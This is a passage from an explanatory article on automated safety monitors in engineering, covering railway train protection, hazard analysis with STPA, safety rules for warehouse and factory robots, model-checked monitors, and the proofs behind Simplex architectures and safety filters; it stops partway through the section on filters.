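# Automated safety monitors that warn operators or intervene to keep systems within safety limits

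## Hazards, safety constraints and what a safety monitor does

A safety monitor is an automated component that watches a system and responds when the system breaks or is about to break a safety rule. Some monitors only warn the person in charge. Others block a command, or take control and move the system to a safer state. Railways have used safety monitors for more than a century. On the New York City Subway, a movable arm beside each signal opens the brake line of any train that passes the signal when it is red. Engineers have since built monitors for cars, aircraft, chemical plants and software, under names such as protection system, watchdog and safety filter.

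A monitor works alongside a primary controller, the human or program that normally runs the system. For example, a train may be travelling at 160 km/h towards a section of track where another train is standing. The driver is the primary controller, and the monitor is an onboard computer that can sound an alarm in the cab and apply the brakes.

### Loss, hazardous state, constraint and safe state

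The loss, or the harm the designers want to prevent, is a collision that kills people or wrecks the trains. Whether a collision happens depends partly on things the designers cannot control. The standing train might pull away in time, or it might be at the far end of a long section. Safety engineers therefore try to prevent an earlier condition, the hazardous state. Nancy Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss together with "a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions". Here, the system is in a hazardous state when the moving train is in a section that another train occupies.

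This definition deliberately leaves out states that the system needs to do its job. A moving train can kill someone, but a railway cannot treat motion as a hazard and still run trains. Leveson makes the same point about air traffic, where it is normal for two aircraft to be in the air and the hazard is that they are closer than the minimum separation.

A safety constraint is a condition that the system must always satisfy, and the hazard is its violation. The train, for example, must not pass the end of its permitted track while another train occupies the section beyond. Analysts have systematic methods for deriving safety constraints, but these constraints can conflict. In Leveson's example, automatic train doors may open only when the train has stopped at a platform, yet passengers must also be able to get out anywhere in an emergency.

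A safe state is one in which the system can remain without a loss. A train is in a safe state when it is standing short of an occupied section of track. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on monitors that can override a controller, suggests a circling path known to be clear. For a spacecraft, it suggests a safe orbit.

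A train can still satisfy its safety constraint when it is too late to prevent a violation. At speed v and steady deceleration a, it needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 160 km/h (about 44 metres per second) and 1.3 metres per second squared, that is roughly 760 metres. A train 500 metres short of the limit at that speed has not yet violated the constraint, but braking cannot stop it in time. A monitor that enforces the constraint has to act while the train is still inside the safe set, the states from which some available action can keep the constraint satisfied indefinitely.

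### Accidents without a broken part

Leveson treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen when a system's design and operation do not enforce the constraints on its behaviour. Engineers traditionally explained accidents as chains of failures and tried to prevent them by making each component more reliable. Component failures are still among the causes in Leveson's account, but a system can also reach a hazardous state when every component meets its specification.

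The Mars Polar Lander is one of her cases. Its landing legs produced spurious signals when they deployed during the descent, which was normal and expected. The software treated those signals as proof of touchdown, in line with what its engineers had been told about them, and shut off the descent engines, causing the spacecraft to crash. The legs and the software had both met their requirements.

An automatic protection system contributed to the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Leveson (2026) recounts in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that operators were warming a reactor after a maintenance stop when the liquid they used, ethylbenzene, reacted unexpectedly with the catalyst and produced gas. Liquid in a separation vessel then rose above its maximum level. The protection system closed the outlet to the flare, which burns off waste gas,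 to keep liquid out of it. This also trapped the gas. Pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded. The protection system had enforced the constraint on liquid in the flare, but doing so contributed to violating the constraint on pressure in the reactor.

Leveson also points to the assumptions about the plant that were held by people and built into machines. Every controller, human or automatic, acts on a model of the process it controls. At Moerdijk, both the designers and the operators believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst, and there were too few temperature sensors to reveal the hot spots that would have shown this belief was wrong. A safety monitor is also a controller, and its model can be wrong too.

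The control view is hard to test as a theory of what causes accidents, because almost any accident, even one that began with a snapped brake cable, can be described in hindsight as a failure to enforce a constraint. The view is more useful in practice, because it makes designers write down the conditions that must hold, and a monitor can enforce only those that are written down.

### The monitor's loop

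According to Leveson, any active protection must detect a condition, measure it, diagnose it and respond before the loss occurs. The European Train Control System (ETCS), which supervises the speed and position of trains, does this several times per second. ERA, the European Union's rail agency, sets out the calculation in *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020).

In the first step of the loop, on-board equipment measures the train's position, speed and acceleration, and track equipment transmits the slopes ahead and the point where the train must stop.

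The computer then makes a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the train's true state. It assumes that the train is going faster than the instruments indicate, by 2.98 per cent in ERA's example of a three-coach passenger train. It allows 3.5 seconds for the emergency brake to take hold and assumes that any acceleration under way continues in the meantime. For dry rails, it uses a deceleration low enough that the train should achieve it in all but one in a hundred million emergency stops, and it reduces that figure further for wet rails.

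The computer can now compare the estimate with the constraint. It forecasts how far the train would travel if the emergency brake came on at this moment, and checks that distance against the distance left. Some older systems react only after the train has passed a red signal, and ERA likens them to "a parachute that opens up too close from the ground".

A monitor's response depends on how much room remains. In ERA's example, a train is travelling at 160 km/h on a gentle downhill slope. At 2,107 metres from the stopping point, the display signals the driver to brake. If the driver does nothing for nine seconds, the train covers 400 metres and reaches the limit of its permitted speed. Beyond that limit, the system adds an audible warning. Four seconds after the train reaches the limit, about 1,530 metres from the stopping point, the computer applies the emergency brake. Some trains try the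 ordinary service brake first, because frequent emergency braking damages both train and track.

Only about 760 of those 1,530 metres are the braking distance at nominal brake strength. The rest is margin for the slope, the delay and the pessimistic assumptions. This margin reduces how many trains fit on the line even when the monitor never intervenes, because the 2,107 metres largely determine how closely one train can follow another at full speed.

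The last step is to hand control back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched monitors, which release control as soon as the danger condition clears, from latched ones, which keep control until a separate release condition is met, such as a set time or a reset by a human. If the danger keeps recurring at the boundary, control can switch rapidly between an unlatched monitor and the primary controller. To prevent this, Leveson recommends hysteresis, making the threshold for returning to normal stricter than the threshold for leaving it. Railway systems can simply keep control. For example, the emergency stop order in ETF's *ERTMS Appendix 2 Glossary* (2019), a list of European rail terms, brakes the train with maximum force until it stands still.

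### From warning to shutdown

A warning leaves the action to the operator, who can respond to things the monitor cannot see. A false warning does little harm. However, a warning cannot help a driver who has fainted, and it is little help to one who has only two seconds to react.

Inhibition only blocks a command, for example by preventing a train from drawing power while a door is open. This is enough when carrying out the command would create the danger, but a train already rolling towards an occupied section will keep rolling if the monitor only blocks further power.

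Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that make partial corrections. These filters pass the primary controller's command through unchanged when it is safe and otherwise substitute the closest safe command. If a driver requested full power near the limit, the filter would allow only as much power as still left room to stop. The filter applies corrections smoothly but requires a more complex calculation than a simple switch.

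In a takeover, the monitor switches to a backup controller, which replaces the primary controller's action with a simple, trusted one. The train brakes fully, while the F-16 fighter rolls to wings level and then pulls up hard. The switch can be abrupt, which wears the machinery and makes passengers uncomfortable. But engineers can verify one fixed manoeuvre in advance, and Hobbs and colleagues report that operators trust a manoeuvre more readily when it matches their own training.

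Shutdown puts the system in its safe state and leaves it there until someone restarts it, so it is an option only if the system has a safe state. Monitors often combine several of these responses. ETCS, for example, first advises the driver and can go on to stop the train.

### Interlocks and ordinary controllers

An interlock prevents two conditions from occurring together, such as a lift moving and its doors being open. The simplest kind works without a computer, measurements or forecasts. Leveson describes a high-power outlet behind a door, with the circuit wired through the door so that opening it cuts the power. A sensor and a controller doing the same job form a small monitor, which has more ways to fail because the sensor can stick or the command to cut the power can get lost.

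Designers accept those extra ways to fail where a physical link would not work, as between a moving train and track two kilometres ahead. Many interlocks now run in software, which blurs the border between the two devices, but they can still be distinguished by what they calculate. An interlock needs only the present condition of the things it connects, whereas a monitor like the one on the train also calculates where the system is heading.

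A safety monitor only enforces limits, while the primary controller operates the system to meet a goal. For example, automatic train operation, the program that can drive an ETCS train in place of a human, controls power and brakes to keep to the timetable. According to ERA's *ETCS control elements (CNT)*, it does not command the emergency brake. Hobbs and colleagues see easier verification as the main benefit of separating the two, because engineers can check a monitor without analysing everything the primary controller might do, and they need not repeat the check each time someone updates the primary controller.

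### False interventions and missed detections

A monitor can be wrong in two ways. It can intervene when no violation was imminent, which is a false intervention, or fail to respond when one was, which is a missed detection.

| | Violation imminent | No violation imminent |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor intervenes** | Correct: the train stops short of the occupied section | False intervention: the brakes stop a train that was in no danger |
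| **Monitor does not intervene** | Missed detection: the train enters the occupied section | Correct: the train continues normally |

If the null hypothesis is that no violation is imminent, a false intervention is a Type I error and a missed detection is a Type II error.

Lowering one rate usually raises the other, because the monitor works from estimates and must use some threshold for intervening. Two trains can have the same speed and distance to go while one has good brakes on dry rails and the other has weak brakes on wet ones. On a dry day, the train in ERA's example could brake fully with 1,200 metres to go and stop with room to spare, but ETCS would already have applied the emergency brake at 1,530 metres. Moving the threshold to 1,000 metres would avoid that intervention, but it would let a train with weaker brakes run past the limit in bad conditions.

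Better information can lower both rates at once. For example, ETCS lets the track operator relax the wet-rail assumption where the rails are known to give better grip.

The balance is harder to strike because real danger is rare. Suppose that one approach in 100,000 is dangerous and that a monitor brakes wrongly on only one safe approach in 1,000. It will then produce about 100 false interventions for every real emergency.

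How many false alarms or missed detections are acceptable in a system depends on the consequences of each. Hobbs and colleagues compare lifts with Auto GCAS, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System that performs the F-16's pull-up. A lift door that reopens for no reason wastes a few seconds or, at worst, makes people take the stairs, but one that fails to detect a person can injure them. Designers can therefore let the door reopen at the slightest sign that someone is in the way.

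A needless automatic pull-up, or false fly-up, interrupts a fighter's mission. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The developers took the problem seriously enough to rank their requirements as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and only then "prevent collisions". This order makes sense even though a missed detection can destroy the aircraft and kill the pilot, because pilots avoid the ground unaided on almost every flight and a system they have switched off cannot prevent any collisions.

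The developers also had to decide what would count as a nuisance. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. The developers used the results to set a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery did not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which recovery was possible.

There are several kinds of evidence about safety monitors. Mathematical proofs can show that a monitor will keep a system safe, provided the model behind the proof is accurate. Controlled trials can isolate the effect of a device, usually on a small scale. Crash statistics and operating records cover real use, where it is harder to tell what would have happened without the monitor. Surveys and observations show whether operators heed a monitor or switch it off. Accident investigations show how monitors go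 wrong, but seldom how often. Software tests measure performance in the situations the testers thought to include.

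## How hazard analysis produces the rules a monitor enforces

A safety monitor needs rules that pair a condition it can measure with a response. Engineers derive these rules from a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) from her view of accidents as control problems. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, summarise it in four steps:

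1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of which people and machines control which, with commands running down and feedback running up.
3. They take each command in the diagram and look for unsafe control actions. These are situations in which giving the command, withholding it, mistiming it or continuing it for the wrong length of time would create a hazard.
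4. They write causal scenarios that explain how each unsafe control action could come about.

In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, an Amazon Robotics presentation at an MIT workshop, Negri (2026) applies these steps to a robot that carries goods around a warehouse. The robot moves among people at up to 2 metres per second, day and night. It navigates and detects people with a laser scanner, a camera and a neural network.

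For a warehouse robot, the losses are a worker's injury or death, damage to the warehouse, and downtime. The hazards are that the robot is too close to a worker, moves fast near one, is in a restricted zone, or is unable to move. The constraints follow from these hazards. The robot must stay farther from people than its braking distance. It must slow to 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person, and to 0.5 metres per second within 1 metre. It must keep out of restricted zones and always be able to move in normal operation. Because of this last constraint, a needless stop is also a hazard, so the analysis covers false interventions as well as missed detections.

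In the control structure diagram, a human operator oversees the navigation software that drives the robot. The diagram shows several gaps. The operator receives only periodic logs and so cannot tell when the neural network is performing badly. The existing safety logic can only let the robot continue or trigger an emergency stop.

Negri then identifies nine unsafe control actions, which include all four types of error:

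| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The motion controller does not order a stop when a person is within braking distance |
| Given when unsafe | The perception software passes on a confident but wrong picture of the surroundings |
| Too early or too late | The motion controller restarts the robot while a person is still 0.8 metres away |
| Too long or too short | The robot stays stopped because of a misidentified object when nobody is there |

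In a causal scenario, misleading feedback often creates a false model of the situation, which then leads to an unsafe command. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, traces the Mars Polar Lander crash this way, from the vibrating legs to the false touchdown signal to the engine shutdown.

Most of the scenarios for the warehouse robot involve equipment that works as designed. In one, workers wear yellow vests, which were not in the neural network's training data. In another, a change of lighting cuts the network's accuracy from 98.2 to 91.7 per cent over three months without setting off an alarm. In a third, a warehouse runs 50 robots on a system designed for 20, and the processing delay grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At full speed, a robot travels 4 centimetres during the shorter delay and 36 during the longer one. In a fourth, radio interference blocks an emergency stop command, and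 nobody finds out because the robots do not acknowledge commands.

These scenarios lead to requirements that engineers can write as rules:

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| A person is within braking distance | Order a stop within 100 milliseconds in 95 per cent of cases, and always within 150 |
| The input is unlike the training data, accuracy is drifting or a sensor is degrading | Slow to 0.5 metres per second or less within 2 seconds |
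| The robot does not acknowledge a safety command within 10 milliseconds | Send it again, up to three times |
| The estimated position is wrong by more than 0.2 metres | Reset the estimate or slow down |
| A safety indicator worsens by more than 5 per cent | Alert the operator, who must investigate within 24 hours |

The existing motion controller carries out the stop, and a new component, the runtime safety supervisor, handles the rest. The last rule only triggers a warning, which suits a slow decline that a person has time to investigate.

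The rule for unfamiliar input slows the robot steadily from 2 to 0.5 metres per second over 2 seconds, during which it travels 2.5 metres. This is good enough when accuracy falls over months, but not when the network fails to recognise someone standing 2 metres ahead. Negri counts all eight safety requirements as satisfied, but this assessment covers only the design, since a pilot with ten robots and a field trial with 120 had not yet taken place.

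### Searching for rules that are safe and permissive

Rules written by hand can leave gaps or restrict a system so much that it becomes useless. The Safety Monitoring Framework (SMOF), a method and software tool from the LAAS research laboratory in Toulouse, searches for rules that avoid both problems. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking* (Machin, Dufossé et al., 2014) explains how the search works.

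It starts from a safety invariant, which is a safety constraint written as a logical formula over quantities the monitor can observe. Their example is a factory robot with an arm mounted on a moving platform. The robot avoids collisions by measuring the distance from its platform to obstacles, so an arm that sticks out beyond the platform could hit someone. The arm must therefore be folded whenever the platform moves at a speed of V0 or more. If v is the platform's speed and a is true when the arm is folded, the invariant is:

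v < V0 or a = true

The monitor has to act before the robot violates the invariant, so the analysts add a margin, m, below V0. This gives three speed bands and two arm positions, or six states in all. The table shows them with the rules that the search eventually produced:

| Platform speed | Arm folded | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| Below V0 − m | Safe | Safe |
| From V0 − m up to V0 | Warning state: lock the arm | Warning state: brake |
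| V0 or more | Warning state: lock the arm | Catastrophic state |

A catastrophic state is one that violates the invariant, and SMOF assumes that the robot cannot recover from it. A warning state is one from which the robot could reach a catastrophic state in a single step. There are three:

- The speed is within the margin and the arm is extended. The platform only has to speed up.
- The speed is V0 or more and the arm is folded. The arm only has to extend.
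- The speed is within the margin and the arm is folded. The platform would have to speed up and the arm extend at the same moment, which is unlikely but possible.

If the monitor braked in every warning state, the platform would be safe but could never reach V0, even with its arm folded. When the arm is folded, the monitor can instead lock it, an inhibition that still lets the platform speed up. Locking the arm would not help when it is already extended, so in that state the monitor has to brake.

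For harder cases, the LAAS tool uses a model checker, a program that examines every possible sequence of states in a finite model. The model includes everything the robot could physically do, so the result does not depend on the primary controller behaving well. The program checks two formulas:

- AG ¬cata. On every path, at every step, the robot is not in a catastrophic state. This is the safety requirement.
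- AG EF s, for every non-catastrophic state s. Wherever the robot has got to, some path still leads to s. This is the requirement for permissiveness, or how much useful behaviour the monitor still allows.

The tool then tries different ways of assigning interventions to warning states. With two interventions, each warning state has four options (neither, either one or both), so three warning states give 64 combinations. The tool builds each combination one state at a time and drops a partial combination once a check shows that it cannot succeed. Three combinations passed for the robot arm. Machin and colleagues chose the one in the table because it has only one state in which the robot cannot remain, the state where the monitor brakes.

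Sometimes no combination passes. The same robot carries boxes, which could slide off if the robot went faster than a limit, V1. Its monitor could brake but could not stop a box from appearing on the platform, so the only safe rule was to keep the robot below V1 at all times, even when empty. The analysts then added the assumption that only the robot's own arm puts boxes on the platform, and the tool found 32 solutions. These are more permissive, but they do not protect against a worker putting a box there by hand.

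Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, had a similar problem with a robot that measures the brightness of runway lights at night. One rule stopped the robot completely when it came near a prohibited zone. The search rejected this rule because a stopped robot can no longer reach every other state. Masson had to relax the requirement to EF s, under which the robot only has to be able to reach each state from its starting point. In practice, someone has to walk out and move the robot after each stop. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* reports that the general permissiveness requirement often prevents a solution, and the tool now lets users specify which functions the robot must keep.

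SMOF handles each invariant separately, then merges the models to check that the rules do not require incompatible actions, such as braking and accelerating at once. At Moerdijk, keeping liquid out of the flare conflicted with letting gas reach it. A check like this could reveal that conflict, but only if the analysts had modelled both constraints.

The method also assumes that the monitor's sensors are perfect, which is a strong assumption, especially when a neural network supplies the measurements. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys monitors that check such networks.

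### Using simulation to place monitors and set thresholds

SMOF uses a margin but does not calculate its size. To calculate it, engineers need to know how fast the system can change and how long the monitor takes to detect a problem and respond. They also have to decide where in the system to put the monitor.

In *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) used a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. They carried out an STPA, wrote monitor rules from the causal scenarios it identified, and then injected faults to recreate those scenarios.

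When the car brakes automatically, its braking controller sends a status signal telling the speed controller to release the throttle. The researchers corrupted this signal, and the car braked and accelerated at the same time. After four seconds, the car's distance from the obstacle had fallen to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4. A monitor at the braking controller caught the fault much earlier by checking that the signal was on whenever the car slowed sharply. Monitors on the network and at the speed controller missed it because both were handling a false signal correctly.

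The researchers also flooded the car's internal network with messages, which delayed the data on distance and speed. This time the network monitor responded first, because it checked the time between messages. The monitor at the braking controller responded later. It checked that the car was slowing down whenever the time to a collision was shorter than the time needed to stop. A monitor close to the source of a fault can therefore respond sooner, and one further along can catch faults that the first monitor misses.

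Simulation can also help set thresholds. Engineers can vary a delay or a speed until the car passes from safe to unsafe, then set the monitor to respond before that point. Gautham and colleagues propose simulating hazards to find this boundary, but their published rules leave the limits as symbols, such as T_safe for the longest acceptable gap between messages. They also do not report how often the monitors would respond wrongly in normal driving, which matters because a threshold chosen only to catch faults early could produce many false interventions.

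### Failed components or unenforced constraints

Engineers disagree about what a hazard analysis should look for. Older methods look mainly for failures. In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace the effects. To build a fault tree, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They can then use the components' failure rates to calculate the probability of the accident.

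The best argument for this approach is that components do fail, and engineers can often measure how frequently. They can use the figures to decide whether a second sensor is worth its cost, which they cannot do with a list of constraints. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, accept that the assumptions behind the failure methods were true, or close enough, for older electromechanical systems. A monitor's brakes, valves and wiring are still components of that kind, and the monitor cannot enforce even a well-chosen rule if the valve it relies on sticks.

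The best reason to look at constraints is that a system can be dangerous or useless even when nothing in it has failed. Leveson and Thomas describe rental cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled the cars on a moving ferry, so drivers could not drive them off at the port. A list of component failures would not have included this event, because no component failed. Failure rates also suit software poorly, because software design errors do not occur at random the way wear does.

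Calculated probabilities can be badly wrong even for hardware. The manufacturer of one aircraft battery expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. One of the malfunctions also cut power to the system meant to remove the smoke. Multiplying the failure rates of the battery and the smoke-removal system, as if the failures were independent, would have greatly underestimated the chance of both failing together.

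Leveson and Thomas say that, in every comparison, STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. This is weak evidence because Leveson developed STPA, and their handbook refers readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops on the method. A longer list of scenarios is also not necessarily better, since some of the extra scenarios may never matter.

The two approaches also overlap in practice. According to a slide presentation published by INCOSE, the systems engineering society, STPA and several failure methods can all find scenarios that are both unreliable and unsafe, but only STPA can find scenarios that are unsafe although everything works reliably. However, the LAAS researchers found a scenario of the second kind with an older method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which analysts apply guide words such as "no" or "other than"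 to each step of an operation. For the runway robot, Masson applied "other than" to loading a map and identified the case of an operator who loads the wrong map and sends the robot into a prohibited area.

The constraint view has the stronger case for deciding what a monitor should watch, because it covers both failed components and working components that interact badly. Engineers still need failure rates to work out how often the finished monitor will be unable to respond.

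### Hazards that the monitor adds

In an STPA, a monitor is another controller, so analysts can examine its commands as they would any other controller's. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) does this for a proposed flight test. A neural network would fly an aircraft into formation behind a piloted one. A monitor would adjust the network's commands to prevent a collision and keep the aircraft inside the test area. A separate envelope monitor would hand control to a safety pilot on board if the aircraft exceeded limits on quantities such as speed or angle of attack.

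The analysts found several ways the collision monitor could itself create danger. It could issue an unsafe command if it received a wrong position for the other aircraft. It could also send a speed in feet per second to equipment that used knots, so a command of 300 feet per second would become 300 knots, or about 506 feet per second. The monitor could also steer the aircraft into the turbulent wake of the one ahead, because its constraints did not include the wake.

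A correct command could come too late if the calculation overran its time slot. The monitor might also find no safe command, for example if the pilot switched it off and then back on when the aircraft was already too close to the other aircraft.

The two monitors could also interfere with each other. A sharp turn to avoid a collision might exceed the envelope monitor's limits, and that monitor would then take control and end the test. Noisy measurements near a limit could cause the same takeover when nothing was wrong. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the collision monitor to stay within the envelope monitor's limits and to intervene only when necessary. It must also check that its inputs are plausible and alert the pilot when it cannot find a safe command. During the analysis, they found that their control structure needed six more signals, including ones that let the crew see the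 network's status and change the monitor's settings.

Many of the analysts' remedies end with the safety pilot taking over. This suits a flight test, but an aircraft with nobody on board would need a substitute for the pilot. The analysts also do not estimate how often any of these hazards would occur, and they leave the designers to set acceptable rates of false interventions and missed detections.

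Negri sets such a figure for the warehouse robot, requiring that fewer than 2 per cent of interventions create a new hazard. For example, a robot that stops suddenly to avoid a person might block another robot. The requirement allows for some harm from the monitor, which is more realistic than demanding none, but testers will have to check what happens after each intervention to tell whether the monitor meets it.

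### Whether the list of hazards is complete

No hazard analysis can show that its list of hazards is complete. STPA makes omissions less likely because analysts examine every command in turn, but only the commands in their diagram of the control structure. For example, an analyst diagramming a rental car would probably leave out a ferry that might carry it, and so could miss hazards that arise on board.

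Gaps can remain even within the diagram. The nine causal scenarios that Negri selected do not explain four of the nine unsafe control actions, including the robot that restarts with a person 0.8 metres away. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal way of writing scenarios, partly so that analysts can check them for gaps.

A model checker can prove that a set of rules enforces an invariant in the model, but not that the analysts wrote down every invariant they needed. For the runway robot, Masson analysed 1,623 possible deviations from the planned operation and reduced them to ten serious hazards. Only four were suitable for the monitor, and the others were left to operating rules or mechanical design.

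Turning those four into invariants still took judgement. One hazard was that the robot might block the runway when an aircraft had to make an emergency landing. The original plan was for the robot to drive itself away, but this relied on its navigation, battery and motors all working. The analysts decided that an operator should fetch the robot instead. The operator would need to know where it was, so the invariant became that the robot must not move without a working communication link. Masson notes that this step has no established method and depends on the analyst's expertise.

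Analysts can also share the mistaken beliefs of the people who design and run the system. The designers and operators at Moerdijk believed that the reaction that caused the explosion was impossible, so a hazard analysis they carried out could easily have left it out.

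## What can be proved about a monitor that takes control

Once engineers have written a monitor's rules, they can try to prove that enforcing them will keep the system out of a hazardous state, whatever the primary controller does. They call this field run-time assurance. Its proofs cover only monitors that intervene, because the outcome of a warning depends on the operator.

### States that are doomed before they are hazardous

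A system's state is a list of numbers that describe it, such as position and speed. The constraint set contains every state that satisfies the safety constraints. The safe set is usually smaller, because it leaves out states in which it is too late to prevent a violation.

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 metres apart. The rear aircraft may be just over 30 metres away but closing too fast to turn, climb or descend in time. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls the risk of steering into such a state the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

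A set of states is forward invariant under a controller if a system that starts in the set never leaves it. To prove a monitor safe, engineers look for a forward invariant set inside the constraint set and design the monitor to act before the system can leave it. The largest such set that any available control could make invariant is the full safe set, or viability kernel. Engineers can rarely calculate all of it for a complex system, so many monitors protect a smaller set inside it and intervene earlier than necessary.

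For a system that jumps between distinct states, such as switching logic, engineers can look for the same boundary by working backwards from a hazardous state. Neogi (2002), in *Hazard Elimination Using Backwards Reachability Techniques in Discrete and Hybrid Models*, traces back to a critical state, which can still lead to the hazard but also has a low-risk next step. Designers then know where they have to prevent the system from moving towards the hazard. Neogi demonstrated the method on a model of an aircraft's altitude switch.

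### The safe set for a vehicle approaching a wall

Hobbs and colleagues derive a safe set for a vehicle moving straight towards a wall. Let x1 be its position, which is zero at the wall and negative in front of it, and let x2 be its speed towards the wall. The control u is the acceleration, which ranges from −1 (full braking) to 1. The constraint is x1 ≤ 0.

Under full braking the vehicle stops after a distance of x2²/2. The distance available is −x1, so the vehicle can stop in time only if −x1 ≥ x2²/2. Doubling both sides and rearranging gives a function that is zero or positive exactly when the vehicle is in the safe set:

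h = −2x1 − x2² when x2 > 0

If the vehicle is standing still or moving away, its speed no longer matters and h is simply −x1.

Two vehicles are each 2 units from the wall. The first has a speed of 1.5, so h is 4 − 2.25 = 1.75. It can stop within 1.125 units, with 0.875 to spare. The second has a speed of 2.5, so h is 4 − 6.25 = −2.25. It needs 3.125 units to stop, so even if it brakes fully from now on, it will hit the wall at a speed of 1.5. Both vehicles satisfy the constraint, but only the slower one is in the safe set.

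While the vehicle is moving towards the wall, h changes at this rate:

dh/dt = −2x2(1 + u)

Under full braking, u is −1 and the rate of change of h is zero, so h stays constant until the vehicle stops. Any weaker braking makes h fall. The safe set is therefore forward invariant under full braking, and a vehicle that starts on its boundary stops just as it reaches the wall.

### When a warning comes too late

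A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If a monitor only warns the driver, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 30 metres before it starts to brake and needs 55 metres in all.

Suppose the obstacle is 40 metres away when the monitor responds. A warned driver starts braking with 10 metres left and hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 8 × 10), or about 15.5 m/s. Automatic braking stops the car 15 metres before the obstacle.

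| Distance when the monitor responds | Warning, with a 1.5-second reaction | Immediate automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| 60 metres | Stops with 5 metres to spare | Stops with 35 metres to spare |
| 40 metres | Hits the obstacle at 15.5 m/s | Stops with 15 metres to spare |
| 20 metres | Hits the obstacle at 20 m/s | Hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s |

Between 25 and 55 metres, only intervention prevents the collision. The width of this zone is the car's speed multiplied by the driver's reaction time, so it is 15 metres at 10 m/s and 45 metres at 30 m/s. Below 25 metres, nothing prevents the collision, though braking still makes it less severe.

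A monitor that can brake as well as warn does not have to warn early enough for the slowest driver. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react needs 75 metres, and a warning at that distance would often sound for drivers who had already seen the obstacle and were about to brake.

These distances assume perfect instruments. Suppose the speed reading could be 3 per cent too low, the distance reading could be 2 metres too long, and full braking begins 0.2 seconds after the measurement. The car's true speed might then be 20.6 m/s. It would travel 4.1 metres during the delay and 26.5 metres while braking, so with the 2-metre error the monitor has to intervene at about 33 metres instead of 25. The readings will usually be more accurate than that, and the car will stop with several metres to spare.

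Monitors also check the state at intervals, and the system keeps moving in between. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, present a program that works out the margin for this and proves it correct. Engineers describe the physics and the available actions but leave the conditions for each action blank. The program fills in the blanks by treating the problem as a game between a controller trying to stay safe and an opponent trying to cause a violation. For a train at position p that must stop before a point e, with speed v and braking rate B, it finds that the train can stay safe if:

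e − p > v²/2B

To allow the train to accelerate at a rate A until the next check, up to T seconds later, it requires more room:

e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B

The added terms cover the distance the train travels before the next check and the extra braking distance it needs if it speeds up in that time. At 160 km/h, braking at 1.3 metres per second squared, the train takes 760 metres to stop. If it can accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared and the monitor checks once a second, the monitor has to forbid acceleration once the train is within about 822 metres of the point where it must stop.

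### The Simplex architecture

The simplest way to enforce a safe set is to switch controllers. A Simplex architecture has a monitor that watches the state, a backup controller that engineers have verified, and a switch that decides which controller's command reaches the machinery. At each check, it goes through these steps:

1. Predict the state that the primary controller's command would produce by the next check.
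2. If that state is in the protected safe set, pass the command through.
3. If it is not, use the backup controller's command instead.

The proof is by induction. The system starts in the safe set. Every command the monitor accepts leads to another state in the set, and the backup controller keeps the system in the set from any state within it, so the system never leaves. The proof does not depend on how the primary controller behaves, so that controller could be a tired driver or a neural network.

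The backup controller affects how permissive the monitor is, because the protected set contains only states from which the backup can recover. In the car designed in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022), the normal controller brakes gently for comfort and the safety controller can use the car's full braking power. At 20 m/s, a backup controller that braked at a comfortable 3 m/s² would have to step in 67 metres from the obstacle, compared with 25 metres for one that braked at 8 m/s².

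A system can also have several backup controllers, each good at recovering from different states. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tried this on a wheeled robot following a path. They calculated in advance which states each backup could recover from under different conditions, and the robot combined the applicable results as it drove. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands. The design kept the robot safe when the researchers injected faults.

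### Filters that change the command as little as possible

Safety filters, which replace an unsafe command with the closest safe one, usually rely on a control barrier function. Such a function, like h in the wall example, is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside.

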